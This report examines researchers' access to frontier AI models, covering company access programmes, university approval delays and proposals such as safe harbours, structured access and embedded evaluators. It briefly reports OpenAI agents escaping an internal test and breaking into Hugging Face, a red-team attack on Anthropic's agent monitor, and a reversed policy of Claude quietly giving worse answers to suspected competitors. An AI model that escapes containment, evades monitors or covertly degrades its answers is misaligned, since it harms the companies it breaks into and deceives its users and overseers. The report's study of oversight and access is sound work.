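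The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original researchers noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own, and they found a few minor results interesting.

The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent used a better dataset but failed in similar ways, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

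The sample was only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also spent months on their own solutions and may have preferred them. The core team discloses that some of its members were publicly sceptical of imminent runaway AI progress. But the papers' faults were not subtle, and the team published the reviews. The team plans tests with newer models, which could produce different results.

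The experiment is evidence against handing entire projects to an agent, but most academics don't need an agent that can work alone. A researcher supervising the agent could have told it to find better data or return to an abandoned idea. The experiment also suggests that access alone won't produce good research, since the Claude agents didn't run out of credits and more credits would not have fixed their papers.

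### When is ordinary access enough?

Universities can already buy API access and download open-weight models. That is enough for most academic work, which needs a model's answers, not its internal states. Some of the safety researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed also thought there was still plenty to learn from inputs and outputs.

Open-weight models are often the better choice for research on language models in general. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that researchers should not choose a closed model just because of its reported performance, since the company behind it doesn't provide enough information for a reliable comparison. Researchers can read open-weight models' internal states for free through the National Deep Inference Fabric or its European counterpart.

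Research that explains a particular closed model's behaviour needs more than ordinary access. An outsider can document a harmful pattern in ChatGPT's answers but can't trace its cause or test a repair inside the model. The same limit applies to research on abilities that first appear in closed models, at least until an open model has them too.

Researchers also have difficulty studying what a model could do without its safeguards. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the abilities of Fable 5 in frontier AI research. Outsiders therefore can't use the public version to properly measure how close AI is to automating such research. Biologists and security researchers can face a related problem when safeguards block their legitimate requests.

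Price is the obstacle for some research that needs only API access. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that repeating experiments enough times to get statistically significant results was expensive unless OpenAI had donated credits. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for each attempt at a project. At that rate, repeating one project 20 times could cost $60,000, excluding GPUs.

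## What do the existing access programmes give, and what do they withhold?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began giving free subscriptions to university scientists. Both companies also run programmes that pay for API use, which many experiments on a model's behaviour require. These programmes make the models cheaper to use, but none offers access to their weights or internal states.

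### OpenAI's seats

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers on 29 July, it promised free access to 10,000 researchers that summer and 100,000 through 2027. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues from the same university. These colleagues counted towards the total, so the first 10,000 seats would cover only 2,000 full teams. By 10 August, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 seats. It put new applicants on a waiting list and decided to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery. If every application was eligible and asked for five seats, about 15% could succeed.

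The free ChatGPT seats that OpenAI first offered academics were roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. In November, OpenAI doubled the target and announced 50,000 new grants in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, but each new grant gives less than one of the original seats.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
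|---|---|---|
| Target | 100,000 researchers | 200,000 researchers |
| Seats per award | Up to five | Up to three |
| Usage limits | Similar to ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan |
| Colleagues | From the same institution | From any eligible academic institution |
| Selection | Lottery | First come, first served |
| Length | 12 months | Up to 12 months |

OpenAI said that most people in the pilot would have stayed within the Plus limits and that smaller grants would let it reach more teams, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). That trade is sensible for most researchers but bad for the minority who would exceed the limits, who probably give the model its longest tasks. Researchers who won seats before the change keep their original terms.

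OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers. The new system favours people who hear about the programme early and can apply at once. It may also disadvantage researchers in some countries. Applications in India were due to open on 30 November, a week after the global round, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026). NDTV describes the Indian offer as part of the same 50,000 grants. Unless OpenAI has reserved some of these for India, researchers there would be competing for them with people who could apply a week earlier.

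By mid-November, about 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined. The new round could add as many as 150,000 more if every recipient brings two colleagues. Even then, OpenAI would need another 30,000 to reach its target.

The July terms required a university to award degrees and have a high level of research activity, which would rule out many teaching colleges. The current help page requires only an "eligible academic institution" in a supported country. OpenAI warns that it may still refuse researchers who meet every condition.

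The models available with a Plus seat and the amount of work it covers can both change. At launch, the seats came with the GPT-5.6 family of models. OpenAI now promises its frontier models in general but says that those available in a researcher's workspace may differ from those in an ordinary Plus account. Models can also start using up the allowance at a different rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* reports that OpenAI had accidentally deducted too little from most users' allowances for its new GPT-6.2 models, and that after it corrected the mistake, they reached their limits 40% faster on the Astra model. If that means each task now uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, the same allowance covers about 29% less work.

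By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on what researchers enter. It may, however, study their applications and conversations, and combine them with public information about the researchers' work or anything else. It says it will publish any findings only in aggregate and without identifying people. Opting not to train on researchers' data therefore doesn't stop OpenAI from analysing a scientist's unpublished ideas.

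### Anthropic's seats

Anthropic announced its offer of 10,000 seats on 27 August. At 25 seats each, 400 full laboratories would use up the offer. OpenAI lets postdoctoral researchers apply directly, while a postdoc can join Anthropic's plan only through the head of the laboratory. But Anthropic accepts nonprofit research institutes as well as universities, and its terms don't require a recent publication.

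Anthropic's plan covers the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and "related fields". Anthropic doesn't define related fields, so an economist or a linguist would have to apply to find out whether they qualify. Companies and contract research organisations cannot join, and the plan is available only in certain regions.

In August, Anthropic said it intended to extend the programme well beyond the first 10,000 seats over the following months. In late November, the programme page still advertised 10,000. According to the page, Anthropic does not guarantee the promotional price until it has verified the applicant, which usually takes five to seven business days.

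The plan now includes some API use. The August terms exclude the API from the discount, but an Anthropic help page lists monthly API credits of $20 for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat. A laboratory pools its credits, up to $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. Five premium seats, which cost $75 a month in total, are enough to reach that limit. A laboratory with 25 premium seats gets the same $500, so the arrangement suits small groups best.

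Biology and chemistry laboratories get less from the plan than the advertising suggests. The programme page promotes Claude for planning chemical syntheses and analysing biological data, but at launch Anthropic limited both fields to Opus-class models.

The discount lasts 12 months from sign-up, or from the launch for laboratories that already had an earlier version of the plan. The subscription then renews automatically at the plan's price at the time. At the current regular price, a laboratory with 25 free standard seats would start paying $500 a month unless it cancelled.

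Anthropic's formal terms also allow it to end a laboratory's discount and deactivate its account after 90 days without activity. The help page mentions only a return to standard prices. Requests that Claude declines to process don't count as activity, so a safety researcher who sent only blocked prompts could, in principle, appear inactive.

Anthropic's data terms resemble OpenAI's. According to the programme page, Claude does not train on researchers' conversations or files. The help page adds that if people opt in or submit feedback, Anthropic may use their conversations to improve its products. Laboratories with confidential data should tell their members that submitting feedback permits this use.

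### Credits for larger projects

OpenAI's free ChatGPT seats for academic researchers came with no API credits at launch, according to *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers* in The New Indian Express. Researchers who need credits can apply to OpenAI's separate Researcher Access Program. It offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months on any publicly available OpenAI model, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year. The programme supports research on AI safety, fairness and social effects, and gives priority to early-career researchers with little funding. It therefore serves people who study models, but gives them only black-box access. The maximum award is a third of the $3,000 in API credits that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each attempt at a research project.

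Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers much more, up to $50,000 per project in credits for using its models. Any researcher may apply, and Anthropic chooses projects on merit. The programme mostly supported biology until August, when Anthropic opened it to other sciences and to work that needs a lot of computing. An earlier round offered up to $30,000 each to as many as 50 projects, according to DIGIT, and the cloud computing company Modal added up to $2,000 of computing for some of them.

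Anthropic also has an External Researcher Access Program that gives credits. Lavinda found no stated duration or measure of results for it in September.

The largest published award for using a model in science is 50 times OpenAI's maximum award for studying how models behave. Both amounts are maximums, so they don't show what a typical researcher receives. A project about AI itself might also qualify for the AI for Science programme.

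Google has no direct equivalent among the 15 access routes Lavinda collected. She considered its Cloud Research Credits but left them out because their page didn't explicitly mention AI. Stanford HAI also distributes Google Cloud credits to researchers. Neither scheme offers academics in general free subscriptions to Google's Gemini models.

### How the programmes compare on the five limits

The table below covers the four company programmes with the clearest published terms. "Standard" means the terms offer no exemption from the model's usual safeguards.

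| Programme | Price | Usage cap | Safeguards | Depth of access | Right to refuse or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, November terms | Free for up to 12 months | Plus limits | Standard | Chat and software tools | OpenAI may refuse eligible applicants |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | Ends when the credits run out or expire | Standard | API | OpenAI selects applicants each quarter |
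| Claude Team plan for scientists | $0 or $15 per seat a month for a year | Premium seats allow five times more use | Standard, with Opus-class models only for biology and chemistry | Chat and software tools, plus up to $500 a month of API use | Anthropic decides who is eligible and may end the offer |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Ends when the credits run out | Standard, though some rare-disease projects may get an exemption | Extra use of Claude or its API | Anthropic selects projects on merit |

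The programmes do almost nothing to deepen access. OpenAI's, for example, is aimed at mathematics and the sciences and, as Axios points out, doesn't give AI researchers the weights and training data they have requested.

The seat programmes don't include a safe harbour either. Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms apply in full to the scientists' plan, so a laboratory that deliberately provokes bad answers has no special protection.

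### From an award to permitted use

Even a generous award is of little use to a researcher whose university won't authorise it. This authorisation gap can consist of delays, extra approvals, responsibilities that nobody has accepted, or no clear way to get a decision. Neither the company nor the university sees the whole process, because the company controls the award and the university controls permission to use it.

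Lavinda examined how well access programmes explain this step. On 19 September 2026 she saved the public pages of 15 programmes for academic and nonprofit researchers. She included the ten that offered frontier models, APIs or computing explicitly meant for AI, published their terms openly, and were accepting applications or planned to reopen. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of the ten, universities or groups of universities ran three, and the last was the US national research resource. Of the five she excluded, three had passed their deadlines and two, from Google and Amazon, offered general cloud credits without explicitly mentioning AI.

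She wrote a codebook with ten items, such as who could apply and how long access lasted, and tried it on three programmes before finalising it. The codebook was then applied to all ten programmes in two model-assisted passes, each without access to the other's answers.

Nine programmes stated at least one condition of eligibility. They were much less clear about what happened after an award:

- Six did not say how long access would last.
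- Seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda did not count the number of awards as such a measure.
- Five or seven, depending on the pass, did not say who was responsible for how the access was used or for people added to the account.
- Eight or nine did not show a clear path from the award to the intended use without further action by the university.

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is one of the six programmes listed without a duration, but news reports at the launch gave it as a year, and OpenAI's help page now does too. Lavinda's count slightly overstates how many programmes measure use. Lavinda credited OpenAI's programme with a measure because the company had published general figures on how scientists use ChatGPT, but those figures did not describe the people who had received free seats. Without that credit, eight of the ten programmes would have no measure.

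The most serious-sounding result, about the path to use, mostly reflects unclear wording. One pass found a definite obstacle in one programme, a possible obstacle in another, and unclear terms in six. The other found no definite obstacles, possible obstacles in five programmes, and unclear terms in four. The only programme that both passes judged clear was the University of Toronto's award of Claude API credits, perhaps because a university that hands out the credits itself has already decided that its researchers may use them.

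### The hypothesis that failed

Lavinda had expected to find many hidden prerequisites, meaning steps that the terms require but do not list as eligibility conditions, and that a researcher cannot complete alone. Each pass found only three across the ten programmes, and the two passes disagreed about where one of them was. She dropped the hypothesis and turned to what happens after the award. Her rule was strict, so it would have missed obstacles that exist in practice but appear on no programme page. Reporting the failed hypothesis makes the study more credible, but its main argument took shape partly after she had seen the data.

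The two passes often disagreed. Lavinda measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. On the path from award to use, the passes gave the same answer for five of the ten programmes. Given how often each pass used each answer, they would have matched on about three by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.5 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.28, which is low.

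Agreement was even lower on the number of eligibility conditions, with a kappa of 0.23. One pass counted 54 conditions and the other 37, largely because a form with several parts could count as one requirement or several. The passes agreed perfectly on what each programme gave, whether it limited the type of institution, and how long access lasted. Those findings are the most reliable, although both passes were model-assisted and could have made the same mistake. Lavinda reports ranges for the disputed items instead of settling on one answer afterwards, which is right given the low agreement.

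### One request at one university

Lavinda also describes her own attempt to use an award, a 25-seat workspace for scientists, at an American university she doesn't name. Under the university's policy, staff had to contact its information technology office before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, and the office would send the request on for review.

She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with scientific literature, public datasets and other unrestricted material, and what approval she needed. The system automatically created a ticket. Eighteen days later, she had received no decision or request for documents, and had not been told who was responsible for deciding. The university still had not replied when she published the paper.

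One case shows that this can happen, but not how often. Lavinda was both the researcher and the subject, and the starting date comes from her own report because her saved screenshots don't show it. Eighteen days would also be fairly short for a full contract review. It is more worrying that she followed the university's detailed policy and still couldn't find out who would decide or when.

Waiting for university permission can use up the award, because Anthropic's 12 months start at sign-up. A laboratory that waits more than 90 days for permission before sending its first request could lose the discount for inactivity.

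Other universities handle the same offer more openly. The University of Maryland has a public guide that explains who qualifies for Anthropic's plan, how to apply, and how a laboratory's workspace fits alongside the engineering school's own Claude plan. The University of Rhode Island's IT office told researchers about the offer directly. Requests may not always go smoothly at either university, but researchers there at least know where to begin.

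Universities that already have a contract with OpenAI may find it easier to use the free seats. If a university uses ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for whole institutions, OpenAI arranges the seats through the university's existing workspace. A poorer university without such a contract may have to work out its rules when the first researcher asks. Two laboratories could therefore get quite different amounts of use from identical awards.

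### How to tell whether an award gets used

Lavinda proposes five things that access programmes should report:

- The first-use rate is the share of awards that lead to any substantive use.
- The time to first use is the wait between the award and that use, reported separately from the time taken to review applications.
- The clearance state records whether the university has approved the planned work, is still considering it, doesn't require approval, or has left the matter unresolved.
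- Persistence is whether the planned work is still going after a fixed period, such as 90 days.
- The accountability disclosure names who is responsible for added users, restrictions on data, and running the workspace.

The companies could probably calculate simple versions of the first, second and fourth from their account records. Anthropic already has to track activity to enforce its 90-day rule. Only the recipient or the university can report the clearance state, which is the most important of the five for detecting an authorisation gap. Without it, a programme whose researchers ignored their universities' rules would look more successful than one whose researchers waited for permission.

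OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, released in November, examines how more than 1,800 scientists in the pilot used ChatGPT. NDTV reports that it covers over 580,000 scientific messages and a survey of 251 participants. Those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI, but OpenAI did not compare them with a group working without it. Because the study covers only people who sent messages, it also can't show how many award holders never started using ChatGPT, or how many were still waiting for their university's permission.

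Lavinda asks universities to publish a matching set of facts, including where to send a request, who decides, what evidence they need, which kinds of data researchers may use, how long a reply should take and how to appeal. A university could do this without approving any more tools.

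## What has been proposed to widen access?

In all these programmes, the company chooses the researchers and can end their access. Researchers have been proposing other arrangements since at least 2022, and governments have added a few. The proposals differ in what researchers would get and, more importantly, in who could refuse them access.

### Structured access

Structured access began as an argument for keeping control with the developer. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that people can use a model without having its file, which they could copy. A developer can therefore keep the file and offer use of the model on certain conditions. His main example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that approved users reached through an API.

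Some conditions on access are use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. Others stop users from modifying or reproducing the model. Without these, the use controls do little, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. Shevlane compares this arrangement to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen the orders.

The chapter's most useful idea for people who study models is a way to examine a model's internals without having a copy of it. A researcher could write code for an interpretability analysis and send it to the developer, who would run it on the private model and return the results. Alternatively, the developer could give trusted researchers a deeper interface if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone copy the model. Shevlane leaves open how much detail a company could return without revealing the model's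 design. The National Deep Inference Fabric already offers something similar for open-weight models.

The developer pays for the infrastructure, which Shevlane admits may be too expensive for academic laboratories that build their own models. He suggests a central hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who should have access to which abilities.

An obvious objection is that this concentrates power in companies with commercial interests. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and that a government could require developers to give outside researchers some minimum level of access for interpretability tests. He also doubts that open release spreads power, because someone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say over how others use it. This is a fair point about politics, but it doesn't help a scientist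 who only wants the freedom to use the model. Minimum access required by law would help her, though Shevlane only sketches the idea.

### A safe harbour for testing

A safe harbour would protect only the access researchers already have. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) focused on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work. The team knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

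Most of these cases are anonymous. In the public one, Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of the paper's authors, an artist, after he showed that its system had a plagiarism problem. The evidence that researchers avoid such work comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that these discussions leave out people who were deterred altogether, and so can't show how common the problem is.

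Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises, a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its rules, such as reporting flaws promptly, keeping the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leaving other people's data alone. Without it, a company might sue under American laws against hacking or bypassing copyright protections. The promise would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any it wrongly suspended.

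The legal promise is easier to keep because a court can decide afterwards whether someone followed the rules, so an attacker gains little by claiming to be a researcher. But a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious requests are still arriving.

The team suggests two solutions. Trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, with each body using its own API keys and taking responsibility for any misuse through them. These might be universities or the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the US public programme that shares computing and other AI resources with researchers. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but run an independently reviewed appeals process, with reasons given for each decision. The first option would be demanding for universities, and one that is slow to approve a free workspace is unlikely to accept responsibility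 for attacks on a chatbot.

After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour, which had covered ordinary computer security, to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. The team thought the new wording still left the scope unclear. Anthropic and Meta also had safe harbours for security research, but each reserved sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made the protection much less reassuring. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which summarises the team's findings, none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection.

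In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with people who find security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* adds that the framework is voluntary and covers people who study safety and other unexpected behaviour. The safe harbour protects a researcher only if the company whose model she tests has adopted it.

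In the same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* still recommended safe harbours as a future measure. It noted that companies could make most of these promises by contract, without waiting for legislation. The proposal costs little and reveals no trade secrets, so its slow adoption is hard to excuse.

### New institutions for public research

Asawa and Gonzalez want new nonprofit institutions that would work at the frontier, responsibly share what they learn, and train both researchers and policymakers. They argue that almost everyone who understands the best models works for a company that regulation would affect. They think outside evaluations don't solve this, partly because the companies decide how much of the results the public sees.

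They compare their plan to patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how an invention works, and to medicine, where approval of a new drug doesn't depend on its maker alone. They also note that the frontier companies began with similar public-spirited aims but needed so much money that they adopted commercial structures. They ask for permanent funding to prevent this happening again.

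Asawa and Gonzalez's diagnosis is more convincing than their plan. Patents work because the inventor gets something valuable, and drug approval works because a regulator can block a sale. The institutions they propose could neither reward companies for sharing their models nor compel them to, so a company could decline. Asawa and Gonzalez say that a blog post can't settle the design and that companies, academics and governments should work it out together.

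Konwinski's research commons would rely less on the companies' cooperation. It would bring together researchers from many institutions and give them frontier-scale computing power, professional support, and public and philanthropic money. He doesn't expect it to match the largest companies' budgets, but he hopes scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

One of Konwinski's reasons is a policy that Anthropic adopted and then reversed in 2026. The policy meant Claude could give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing model, without telling them. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make it.

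Konwinski's model for the commons is the early internet, which engineers built on open protocols that no company owned. The comparison makes the plan look easier than it is, because anyone could copy a protocol for almost nothing, while Konwinski puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. He reports that researchers at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to create the commons, but his essay gives no budget, legal form or rule for choosing who may join. No outside company could withdraw a model that the commons had trained itself, but Konwinski says the commons also needs access to state-of-the-art models, which companies could refuse.

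### Parity with company staff

*Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for "model access parity", under which outside safety researchers, auditors and others working to make AI go well could use nearly the same models as the companies' own staff. The author counts the gap as small if outsiders would rather work 20% faster than switch to the insiders' models. The post is mostly about use access. Philanthropists may soon spend billions of dollars on AI labour for safety work, and the author wants them to be able to pay for work by the best models.

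The author gives five possible causes of a gap, starting with the one expected to matter most:

1. A company or a government may decide not to release a model at all.
2. Staff may use a model for months before its release.
3. The public version may have safeguards that the internal version lacks.
4. Outsiders may be unable to afford as much use, or may run into usage limits.
5. Staff may be able to fine-tune a model, or build software around it, in ways that outsiders can't.

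The post illustrates the second cause with numbers from the AI Futures model, which forecasts how AI might accelerate its own development. The figures below are forecasts of how much faster software research would go with AI than without it.

| Forecast date | Company staff | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
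| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

On these numbers, a three-month delay gives staff an advantage of 1.4 times in June 2028 and about 20 times in May 2029, because progress is so much faster by then. The author marks the outsiders' figures for 2028 as guesses and expects the table to exaggerate the gap, since outsiders would often do work that AI speeds up less than software work. If AI doesn't speed up its own development as forecast, a three-month delay will remain a modest inconvenience.

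The author thought it plausible that the models of mid-2026 would be the last generation to be widely released. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer ones since. But the author didn't expect safeguards to contribute much to the gap, and may have underestimated them. Safety researchers replied that cybersecurity safeguards had become a serious obstacle to their work, and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could only use Fable 5 with its restrictions on AI research.

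The suggested routes to parity with AI companies are for outsiders to persuade company staff, ask companies to publish their access policies, or buy a data centre and rent it to a company in return for access to its models. None of these would give outsiders a right to parity. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested a much stronger rule, under which the public could use any model that a company's employees can use. This would remove the company's discretion over access, but would also put powerful models on sale before anyone had finished testing them.

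### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have recently given some outsiders access much like an employee's, though not for research of the outsiders' own choosing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which independent evaluators work inside a company and can examine its systems, speak to its staff and read its internal documents. Inspectors already work on site at banks and nuclear plants.

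The case for this became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran the first trial in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

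In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

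Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is an awkward choice because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

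Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve whole reports, but that it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts.

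Academics will mostly benefit from embedded evaluation by reading the results. The companies choose the evaluators, and a university group with a good question has no obvious way to apply. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also want companies to provide whatever evaluators request or give them a specific reason for refusing. The reports could be valuable to a researcher who studies how companies monitor their agents, but she still couldn't run an experiment the evaluators hadn't thought of.

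### What governments have asked for

The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, addresses universities more directly than the other official documents covered here. It recommends working with technology companies to increase researchers' access to private-sector computing, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot. It also calls for a better market in computing power, because academics often can't afford the long contracts that large cloud companies require. The plan also proposes events where academics would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses.

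These recommendations to federal agencies don't oblige companies to contribute anything. NAIRR does provide access, but it depends on what companies choose to donate. A university researcher who is refused access to a particular model has no claim against its developer.

The European Union goes further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose serious risks. The evaluators should have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This is much deeper access than the companies' academic programmes offer. But the code leaves a lot of room for disagreement over what "adequate" means, and the company appoints the evaluators.

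University researchers have a better chance of getting access under a separate part of the code, which covers monitoring after release. With some exceptions, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, publish the criteria for selecting them, and not retaliate against those who test responsibly. This combines a form of structured access with a safe harbour. These rules cover only research on serious risks. Companies can also reject applicants, and they can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

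### Could researchers have a right to access?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives European researchers a legal right to some of the data held by very large online platforms. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, and can keep the data secure. Her project must help people understand risks that the platforms pose to society in the EU, or how well the platforms deal with them. If the regulator approves, it tells the platform to provide the data.

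The platform has 15 days to object. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides.

Longpre and colleagues explain that researchers came to want such protection because social media companies had blocked the accounts of people studying their platforms and sent them legal threats. Voluntary cooperation had some success. Meta shared user data with independent researchers through the University of Michigan, a trusted intermediary. This suggests that a university can look after sensitive material for a company that is willing to share it.

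Much of the European procedure would suit study access. A regulator could vet a researcher and order a company to run her analysis on a private model, using Shevlane's arm's-length method to protect the weights. The company could object that the results would reveal too much and suggest returning less detail.

The law would need to settle who pays for the computing, because every experiment on a model uses expensive computing, whereas a platform can copy an existing dataset fairly cheaply. It would also need to address leaks, which could be worse than the privacy violations caused by stolen platform data, because stolen weights would give away the company's main product along with any dangerous abilities it has.

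Another problem is that a legal right of access can take years to use or enforce. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, but the procedure for requesting non-public data opened only in October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social media company X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, two years after opening its investigation. If researchers had to wait even six months for access to a model, newer models might have replaced it before they began.

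The platform law covers research on the platforms' risks, so an equivalent for AI would not give use access to a chemist who wants help with a synthesis. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy blueprint, contains the closest proposal to what she needs. It would forbid model providers from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers on price, speed or quality of service. The rule would also apply to a provider's own use of its models, which could narrow the gap in access between its staff and outsiders. A university would still have to pay, and a provider could presumably refuse a request on good safety grounds if it applied them equally to everyone.

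### Can the company still say no?

| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | The developer, unless a government or outside body sets the rules | Mainly the developer | Yes, unless the law requires some access |
| Safe harbour | Courts, independent reviewers or an appeals process | Researchers pay for their own use | It can refuse to adopt one, but has less discretion afterwards |
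| Public-interest institutions | Not settled | Governments, industry and philanthropists | Yes |
| Research commons | Not settled | Governments, philanthropists and willing companies | Yes for its own models, but not for the commons' models |
| Model access parity | The company | Mostly philanthropists | Yes |
| US Action Plan | NAIRR, within what companies contribute | Government and companies | Yes |
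| EU code of practice | The company, under rules it has signed | Mainly the company | It can reject an applicant but usually can't avoid outside evaluation |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company or the evaluators | Yes |
| A right like that to platform data | A regulator | Not settled | It can object, but the regulator decides |
| Neutrality rule | The law | The customer | Only for a good reason |

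Most of these proposals, including nearly all that have been put into practice, still let the company refuse access. The clearest exceptions would require new legislation.

The companies give several reasons for keeping this power. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Reuters' sources say both companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring them from working at two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may fear legal and reputational damage if an outsider finds wrongdoing. That fear is understandable, but it is a bad reason for the public to let companies keep control.

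Governments have also made it harder for companies to promise permanent access. After the American directive against Fable 5, RUSI wrote that access to frontier models was increasingly a matter of national security and that outside evaluators were moving closer to government security institutes.

These reasons deserve more weight for some types of access than for others. RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts to produce a matrix of access types and their risks, which is a better starting point than one rule for every outsider. A company has strong grounds for refusing to share the weights of a frontier model, and reasonable grounds for caution about sharing its internal states or versions with fewer safeguards. Neither secrecy nor security explains why it couldn't publish its selection criteria, give reasons when it rejects a researcher, or let an independent body hear appeals.

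## What would wider access cost, and who would pay?

A year of ChatGPT Pro for 100,000 researchers would cost $240 million at list price. Giving each of them AI agents that work all day could cost $7.5 billion, more than 80% of the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation. Both figures are for use access. Researchers who test a model through the API pay the same token prices, but fine-tuning or access to internal states would also take time from the company's engineers and security staff.

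### The price of 100,000 seats

The smaller figure, $240 million, is the list price of 100,000 seats at $200 a month for 12 months. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million through 2027 to outside scientific research. Besides the seats, that commitment covers NextGenAI, a $50 million programme for research institutions, and OpenAI's work on the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy project. The seats at list price plus NextGenAI would already come to $290 million, so OpenAI probably values the seats below list price.

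OpenAI has since doubled the programme's target to 200,000 seats while cutting its list price from $240 million to about $91 million, assuming ChatGPT Plus still costs $20 a month, as it has for years. About 20,000 researchers joined on the original terms, and their seats have a list price of $48 million a year. The other 180,000 seats have the lower limits of ChatGPT Plus and add $43 million.

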